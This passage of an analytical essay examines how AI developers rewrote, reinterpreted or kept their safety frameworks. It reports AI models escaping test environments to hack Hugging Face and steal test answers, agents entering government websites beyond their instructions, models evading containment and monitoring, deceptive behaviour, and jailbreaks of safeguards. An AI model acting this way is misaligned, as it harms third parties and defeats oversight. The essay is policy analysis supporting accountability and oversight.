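Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

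Karnofsky disagrees with part of this account. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the rewrite the next month. He saw the rewrite mainly as a way to correct design flaws. He never regarded a voluntary pause as a core aim of these policies, and he thinks a company that paused alone today would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire.

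He does credit the old policy with one real success. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to build filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests. This took far more than research. Staff had to fit the filters into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the model ran the same filters. Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed this without something very like the policy. (Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that the filters achieve much. He estimates that about ten hours' work will get round the safeguards on any current model, though he says he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question.)

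Karnofsky says the earlier urgency disappeared when Anthropic prepared for the next level. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years. In his account, staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or they could improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply very soon.

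### How a limit can soften through measurement

Karnofsky also says everyone knew that if Anthropic declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

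The pressure matters because it can weaken a limit without changing its text. Suppose that failing to spot a dangerous model would cost a company 10. If declaring a model dangerous means adding filters that cost 1, the company does best to declare it dangerous whenever it puts the chance of danger above 10%. If it means a long pause that costs 9, the company does best to wait until the chance is above 90%. A model with a 50% chance of being dangerous would therefore be declared over the threshold if the framework required filters and under it if the framework required a pause, even with the same evidence and the same definition of danger.

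The numbers are invented, but they show why a rule with harsher consequences may not be more binding. Harsher consequences give the company a reason to demand more proof before it makes a finding that triggers the rule. Staff might do this without lying, by asking for one more study or giving more weight to the capability tests that the model failed.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were necessary, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Those safeguards were practical to implement, so the company could act cautiously. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had applied the same caution at the next level, it might have had to pause for years over a danger it couldn't demonstrate to anyone else.

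Another case gives Karnofsky's denial some support. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which was one of the policy's thresholds. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". The opposite finding would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, but would not in itself have required a pause. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so it gained little from the lenient finding. Outsiders cannot similarly check decisions Anthropic made in private, and Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, although he volunteered an account that embarrasses his employer.

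Karnofsky argues that risk reports will be more honest now that a bad finding no longer triggers a pause. That seems right, and it follows from the example above. But without the pause, less happens when the company does find serious danger. GovAI points out that a pause would alarm the public and governments more than a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk but justifies a release.

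Some of the pressure also remains, because the threshold for automated AI research still helps determine when outside review becomes compulsory. Anthropic redefined that threshold in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 of its policy. Under the July 2026 wording, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. If progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI's help, and AI restores it to normal, that does not count as a doubling, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. The reasoning is sensible, but it shows how much can depend on a definition the company writes itself.

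### Was a promise broken?

Many people outside Anthropic thought the company had made a binding commitment. Habryka says staff told him this more than a dozen times and urged him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls warning them that no company could protect its models from state-backed hackers, and predicting that Anthropic would change its requirement to do so before it had to meet it. He says almost everyone he spoke to there dismissed this.

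In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he meant only that the policy stated what the conditions were, and that he never claimed they would not change. Mowshowitz finds this hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the exchange.

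Critics also argue that breaking one promise makes the company's other promises less credible. Ruben Bloom says Anthropic staff reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they pointed instead to the scaling policy, whose commitment to pause Anthropic has now dropped too. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has no commitments left, "only statements of intent". He adds that people based their career decisions and their support for the company partly on what they had heard.

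Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how much cooperation there would be by now, and was trying to work out which firm commitments would achieve the most. Habryka answered that a commitment is not firm while the company is still experimenting with different ones.

Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism. The policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but he concedes that people could easily take it for a binding promise and that the company was responsible for this. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser rule is dishonourable. He also denies that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, since this change took about a year of effort. He argues that waiting to change the policy until a model was about to cross a threshold would have set a worse example for other companies.

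The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz prefers that Anthropic retreat openly rather than change the policy quietly just before a release. But they object that a company should still face the consequences of having made a promise, even when it is right to break it.

GovAI reaches a similar view by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which by its own reasoning would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and later used the exception for rivals, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something else. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to prefer the third option, because they think it is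 better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They also think the roadmap and the risk reports partly make up for the loss of the pause commitment. They still criticise Anthropic for setting its own goals and judging its own progress.

### The case in the economic model

Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause without the agreement of any regulator, investor or customer. Slashdot reports that its chief executive and board approved the new policy unanimously.

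Anthropic's sunk investment is harder to identify. In the two-payment model, the rescuer gives in because it has already invested in a half-finished project. Anthropic had no finished model that the limit was holding back. A long pause would instead have risked its place among the leading developers, which had taken years of spending to build. The case therefore resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example more than a failing project, because the company made a promise when it required little and withdrew it as the time to keep it approached.

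What Anthropic learned after adopting the policy partly explains the change. The ambiguity of the tests seems to have surprised it, and Karnofsky recalls that hopes for strict regulation were near their peak when the policy first appeared. But Anthropic had already considered rivals, which the 2023 text mentioned in a footnote. It also says it recognised from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would be helping by then. Karnofsky thought at the time that if this help never came, people would eventually "figure something out". So the commitment was already weak at the higher levels, where keeping it would require the greatest sacrifice.

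Expectations about whether Anthropic would pause varied widely. Many staff seem to have believed it would, or at least said so. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong review published before Anthropic rewrote the policy, argued that the text did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to make one. GovAI's researchers had also thought a pause unlikely, which is one reason the change worried them less than it worried others.

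The economic theory predicts that people prepare less for a limit they expect to escape. Karnofsky's account matches this, since staff worked urgently towards ASL-3 but drifted on the level above. He favours another explanation, that people stop trying when a target is out of reach, however strictly someone enforces it. The two explanations are difficult to separate because everybody also expects the company to relax an impossible target. One detail favours the economic theory. If staff had been sure that the limit would hold, an impossible target should have led them to plan for a long pause, but Karnofsky describes them hoping that it would not come to that.

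The roadmap will test his explanation. Its goals are achievable, but missing them does not trigger a pause. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews to be enough to make Anthropic meet them, and he thinks most of the old policy's force came from similar pressures. Mowshowitz expects the company to release its models almost no matter what, and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever takes a long pause that seriously harms its own interests.

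## How have other companies changed, reinterpreted or missed their limits?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment by publishing a new policy and defending it. OpenAI, Google and xAI have more often left the wording of their limits unchanged. OpenAI read one of its requirements narrowly, Google relied on an old safety assessment for an updated model, and xAI decided that its rule did not cover a model that had failed the test. OpenAI and Google have also rewritten their frameworks, in both cases removing fixed triggers for testing.

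The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, raised all three disputes. Gallagher, whose article describes them, writes for the group, which wants outsiders to set the standards. Its claims therefore need checking against the companies' own documents.

### Reinterpretation: GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software and can work through long tasks by itself. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

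OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level of hacking capability, but it could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, states that the model passed the warning level on all three hacking tests. In one of them, a set of simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for the previous Codex model.

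OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, perhaps by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. If it is also good at hacking, it might break through the controls its developers use to monitor it.

OpenAI did not have all of these safeguards. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but it checked the model's actions only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. It argued that no such report was due. It said it had meant that the safeguards apply when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI called its wording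 "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, but the column of required safeguards next to it contains no such condition. Another table better supports the company's reading. It lists long-range autonomy as a separate capability, and the possible response is to require a misalignment report if the model is also High in some category. That would be redundant for cybersecurity if a High rating were already enough on its own. But it would not be redundant for biology, so the critics' reading also fits both tables.

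The ambiguity predates the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review written when the framework was new, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggered the safeguards but noted that autonomy might be needed too. Others see no ambiguity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it first.

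Even under its own interpretation, OpenAI needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and staff judgement. The evidence was mixed. US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking tasks, but the security firm Irregular reported that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks.

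OpenAI therefore treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no reliable way to rule that out either. The first assumption required safeguards that OpenAI had spent months preparing, and the second excused it from safeguards it did not have. One would expect this from Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic, although OpenAI's staff may have sincerely believed both findings.

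OpenAI could have taken a middle course by accepting that the misalignment requirement applied and arguing in a report that the model was not capable of acting autonomously. The framework lists this as one of five kinds of argument that can satisfy the requirement. Instead, OpenAI treated autonomy as a condition for needing a report at all, which put the burden of proof on anyone who thought the model was autonomous.

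The narrow reading did not help OpenAI for long. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card records that it soon applied its High cybersecurity protections to a general-purpose model as well. In July 2026 two more OpenAI models, one of them the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that they operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that a model that could do this clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review. The incident shows how little time OpenAI had to build the safeguards it had decided it did not yet need, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the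 same ability five months earlier. By August OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Scope: Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. According to Gallagher, it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

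Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google assesses a model's risks for its first outside release, and again if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that they supported the launch.

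Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published a separate safety document for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

The timing suggests but does not prove which model Deep Think was using. The two scores exaggerate the change because Deep Think has more time to reason than ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing it with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. ARC-AGI-2 also does not test whether a model can cause harm.

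Still, Google's rule refers to performance in general, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase. The better defence is that the rule requires an assessment, which the further evaluations may have satisfied, and that passage does not require Google to publish it. But if the old evaluations covered Deep Think, it is unclear why Google ran new ones, and if they did not, Google's first answer was wrong.

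### Exemption: xAI and the MASK test

xAI's rule left less room to argue about words. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. One week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the model was designed for coding, so the threshold did not apply.

xAI's rule is meant to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, which Gallagher says is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. Someone who wants help with a program may not care whether a model would lie about history, but a model that falsely reports that its code has passed every test could do more damage than one that lies in conversation. Gallagher mentions no exception for coding models in the rule, which xAI had published only a week before.

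xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it is "just below the threshold" only if it measures lying.) The rule may have worked here, since the newer model lied much less often than the coding model. Or xAI may have worked on the score until the model passed and then stopped. A result one point inside the limit fits either explanation.

xAI had also missed the deadline for a framework it promised at the Seoul summit. Its first draft, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and the usable version came six months late. During those six months, xAI barely had a limit that it could break.

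### Rewriting: what happened to the compute triggers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all once tied repeat testing to growth in effective compute. None of them now relies on such a trigger.

| Company | Early trigger | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: effective compute more than doubles, or there is a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards reports do not cover |
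| Google DeepMind | May 2024: every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of further training on a finished model | September 2025: the first outside release, then any version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
| Anthropic | October 2024: every fourfold increase, or six months of later improvements | July 2026: a risk report every three to six months, and extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |

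These intervals differed a great deal. If a company's effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would have led to about six rounds of testing, Anthropic's to three and Google DeepMind's to two. The commitments differed in strength too. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google wrote that it was "aiming" to test this often. *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, a critical review, pointed out that an aim is not a commitment.

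Google planned to design its tests so that a model would set off a warning while it was still a sixfold increase in compute, or three months of further training, away from a dangerous level. As long as Google tested at least that often, a model could not go from safe to dangerous between two rounds. The warning margin had to match the testing interval, so without a fixed interval it is hard to say how large the margin should be. OpenAI's 2025 framework is criticized in the review for not including a margin at all.

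The companies had a good reason to stop relying on compute. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A trigger based on training might have missed the Deep Think update, for instance, if the gain came from letting the model think for longer. This is a reason to add other triggers, but OpenAI could still have kept the doubling rule as a minimum.

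OpenAI also loosened the rule on when tests happen. In 2023 it promised to test models before, during and after training. Under the 2025 framework, it tests a model during development only if its own forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI's list of twelve key changes in the new version does not mention that it removed the compute trigger.

### OpenAI's risk categories

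The same revision removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model was rated High in persuasion if its writing could sway people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would have had to add safeguards before releasing a model rated High. It now deals with persuasion through its guidelines for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations into misuse.

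OpenAI said it would track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It based these criteria partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Persuasion did not meet the criteria, and OpenAI thought many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions from society as a whole.

Opinion was split. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an unnamed safety researcher said that persuasion is difficult to test before release and that usage rules are a reasonable way to handle it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, said it would be a "troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that others can deal with moderately persuasive models but sees no way for society to cope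 with one at the Critical level. His objection is hard to answer, because OpenAI could have dropped the lower levels and kept the Critical one.

OpenAI also changed a limit on autonomy. In 2023 it classed a model as Critical if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet with minimal human help. A Critical rating would have stopped further development until there were sufficient safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI moved this ability to a "research category". If a model acquires the ability, OpenAI's listed response is to start tracking it. OpenAI said it did not yet understand the danger well enough to set a proper threshold.

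OpenAI also changed its release limit, though by less than it seemed. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. But the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so OpenAI could always have released a model with dangerous abilities if its protections were good enough. It planned to check those protections by repeating its ability tests on the protected model. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed, and the critical review agrees, because a model that refuses a plain request may still comply when a user tries to trick it.

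OpenAI replaced the ceiling with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It now looks at better evidence, but it has no fixed level to meet. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, its staff needed about ten hours to write a message that got round them. With up to 200 attempts at each request, the message worked on 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimized, partly because it expected its monitoring to catch people who did this. That judgment may be correct, but the framework gives no figure at which OpenAI would have had to decide otherwise. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, that the framework does not guarantee any particular protection.

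OpenAI dropped some promises that it had reportedly failed to keep. In 2023 it said independent auditors would check its test results and it would test versions of its models specially trained for misuse. According to the critical review, OpenAI ignored both promises. Under the 2025 text, outside evaluators test a model if they are available and OpenAI decides that it needs deeper testing. The reviewer considers this weaker but more honest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping the requirement to test specially trained versions, although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

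Companies have also tightened their rules. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, one way for a model to reach the Critical level was to find and exploit flaws in all software. In 2025 OpenAI lowered that threshold to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a less capable model would now qualify. In April 2026 Google raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI added its requirement for safeguards against misalignment in 2025, but it read the cybersecurity version narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to which it could have applied.

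### The same routes in state budgets

The subsidies, unpaid taxes and easy loans that kept failing socialist firms open match the AI cases fairly well.

| How the AI limit gives way | Closest way of softening a budget | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting: compute triggers, persuasion | An open subsidy | The old and new texts, if they compare them |
| Exemption: Grok Code Fast 1 | Letting one firm leave its taxes unpaid | The rule and the failing score |
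| Reinterpretation: GPT-5.3-Codex | An easy loan that the bank records as sound | The company's account of what it meant |
| Scope: Deep Think | Renewing an old loan without checking the borrower again | Very little, unless the company publishes new tests |

The less visible ways of relaxing a limit are hard to count, and a tally of published changes will miss them. A subsidy appears in the state's accounts and somebody has to approve it, but an easy loan looks like any other until the firm fails to repay it, and the banker can sincerely say that he expected repayment. Similarly, nobody outside OpenAI can show that its reading of the framework was dishonest.

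AI companies may switch from one way of avoiding a limit to another, as Hungarian firms did when they lost state support and stopped paying their suppliers instead. The method may depend on how the company wrote the rule. xAI had set an exact number and could hardly dispute the score, so it disputed whether the rule covered the model. OpenAI and Google had written their rules in words and could argue about what the words meant. Companies that replaced compute triggers with terms such as "material" and "plausible" avoided the embarrassment of missing a fixed interval, but made disputes like the one over Deep Think more likely.

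The law may also give companies more reason to insist that they never broke a rule. Since January 2026, California has required large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes an open breach riskier. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. But if companies do switch methods like this, more precise wording will not make a limit much harder to evade while the company also decides which models it covers. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

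## When have companies kept to a limit at a cost?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made sacrifices to keep their models within safety limits, mostly since August 2026. These cases are evidence against the prediction that a company will always excuse itself from its limits, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the company held back. In some cases the company had written down beforehand what would make it stop, and that condition was met, while in others it decided to stop without a prior rule. Only the cases with a prior rule directly test whether companies relax their limits, because a company cannot break a limit it never stated.

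A company that holds back by choice still shows that it will give something up. But if it announces three such pauses, outsiders cannot tell whether it had good reason to pause three times or thirty. If the company has a rule for when to pause, they can, at least in principle, count how many times the rule's condition was met and how many of those times the company paused.

| Case | What prompted it | Main cost | How long it lasted | What ended it |
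|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stricter safeguards, May 2025 | A rule in its policy | Engineering work and blocked customers | At least nine months | Nothing so far |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer 2026 | A security incident | Delayed research | Two weeks | Stronger security for training |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, August 2026 | A threshold in its framework | A later release and extra computing | Just under four weeks until release | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
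| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | A planned October release | Seven weeks until the next Astra model | A newer model took its place |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | A new internal requirement | At least six weeks | Until January or later | Not yet over |
| Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon, 2026 | Its own restrictions on use | Designation as a supply-chain risk | Unresolved in mid-November | Not yet over |

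### Anthropic's safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic's first use of its ASL-3 safeguards, for Claude Opus 4, is a clear case of a company following its own rule at a cost. Its policy required the safeguards unless Anthropic could show that the risk was low. It could not, so it accepted the work and the customer complaints that came with the filters.

Anthropic did not have to hold the model back, however, because the safeguards were ready in time. This is partly a success for the rule, since a hard limit is supposed to make people prepare. But Anthropic had also just narrowed its security standard, and the case cannot show whether the company would have delayed the launch if the filters had been late.

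### The Astra slowdown

OpenAI did delay a model in August 2026, but two things pushed it toward this at about the same time: its framework and the July incident in which its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents within three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered.

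In response to the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy and included some training for Astra.

No threshold required the two-week pause, because OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level, where the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI later linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

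On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. OpenAI promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required this step. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, tightened the protection of its weights, and halted any work on the model that did not meet the new controls.

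The rule seems to have had an effect of its own. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. After its finding about Astra, it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it watches, so each extension uses a lot of computing. The company also reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards, and a significant number of projects had yet to meet them on 18 August.

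The cause of the longest hold is less clear. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, on hold for more than two weeks and restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. It had cited both the break-in and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was some weeks late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI had then taken extra time to make the launch safe.

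OpenAI still deserves credit for acting before it had proof. A company under the kind of pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic might have asked for another month of tests. Six months earlier, OpenAI had given itself the benefit of the doubt about whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act autonomously, but it did the opposite with Astra. However, the break-in had already forced it to start building better isolation and monitoring, so the finding added less to its burden than it would have in the spring. A lenient finding would also have been much harder to defend just after OpenAI's models had hacked another company.

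### How OpenAI came to release Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after the warning. OpenAI kept the model's rating at Critical, which it had confirmed on 1 September after Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. It approved the release under its existing framework. It had announced a revision in August but had not published a looser version.

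OpenAI released Astra because it judged that its safeguards now reduced the risk enough. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and planted security systems as bait, which the model could attack instead of solving its task. Sol took the bait in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

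So the rule worked more or less as written, with one large reservation. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI did not specify what safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, and it promised to halt further development until it did. In August it halted only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. That keeps the promise only if the new controls count as the missing standard. In that case, OpenAI was setting the standard while trying to meet it, with a nearly finished model waiting. It did not need to loosen the framework, because it had left the hardest part, which safeguards are enough at the Critical level, undefined.

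OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in the safeguards. The company relies partly on software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised plans. But InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how well Astra's reasoning can be monitored. The framework sets no numerical limit on such a decline.

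### A finished model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

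This is a better test of the economic theory than a delay during development, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model. The theory predicts that a company will be tempted to excuse itself from its limit at that point, but OpenAI did not do so.

The sacrifice was moderate, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it was giving up an improvement to a product it was already selling. It published system cards for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October and for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The decision also had some publicity value because OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models.

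It is harder to tell whether a rule required the decision. OpenAI's published framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour. Jain called the company's bar "extremely high" but gave no figure. Some of the tests are public. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, has sections on whether the model respects warnings, accepts an automatic reviewer's decisions, leaves bait alone and avoids deceiving users. If OpenAI had announced in advance the scores a model needed on such tests, outsiders could have checked whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed and whether the model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) passed. Because it did not, they have to trust that OpenAI held both models to the same standard.

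OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* was describing how the company was resuming, so the pause probably lasted about a month. Meanwhile, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet, and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI therefore used the extra time to find specific weaknesses, but it had again paused in response to an accident.

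Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had already told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Predictability matters because, as Kornai argued, people act on what they expect. A team can't plan for a pause that depends on the next accident, but if it knows which test results would delay its launch, it can work on them from the start.

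### From pauses to standing requirements

OpenAI has since made some of these emergency measures routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the company's requirements, as of 18 November 2026, for three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in closed environments. When its own staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. When outsiders use the model, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The company says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

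OpenAI trains its models offline, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools because the July break-in showed that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

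An automatic stop works like a small hard limit because nobody has to decide in the moment to lose money. In August, OpenAI similarly made stopping the default in its monitoring. Staff must pause the activity if a highest-priority alert goes off and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI therefore has to stop when staff are unsure about an alert, whereas its uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy had let it carry on.

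However, these rules interrupt work for only minutes or days, and the expensive decisions still depend on judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would make it a requirement.

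### Anthropic's training delay

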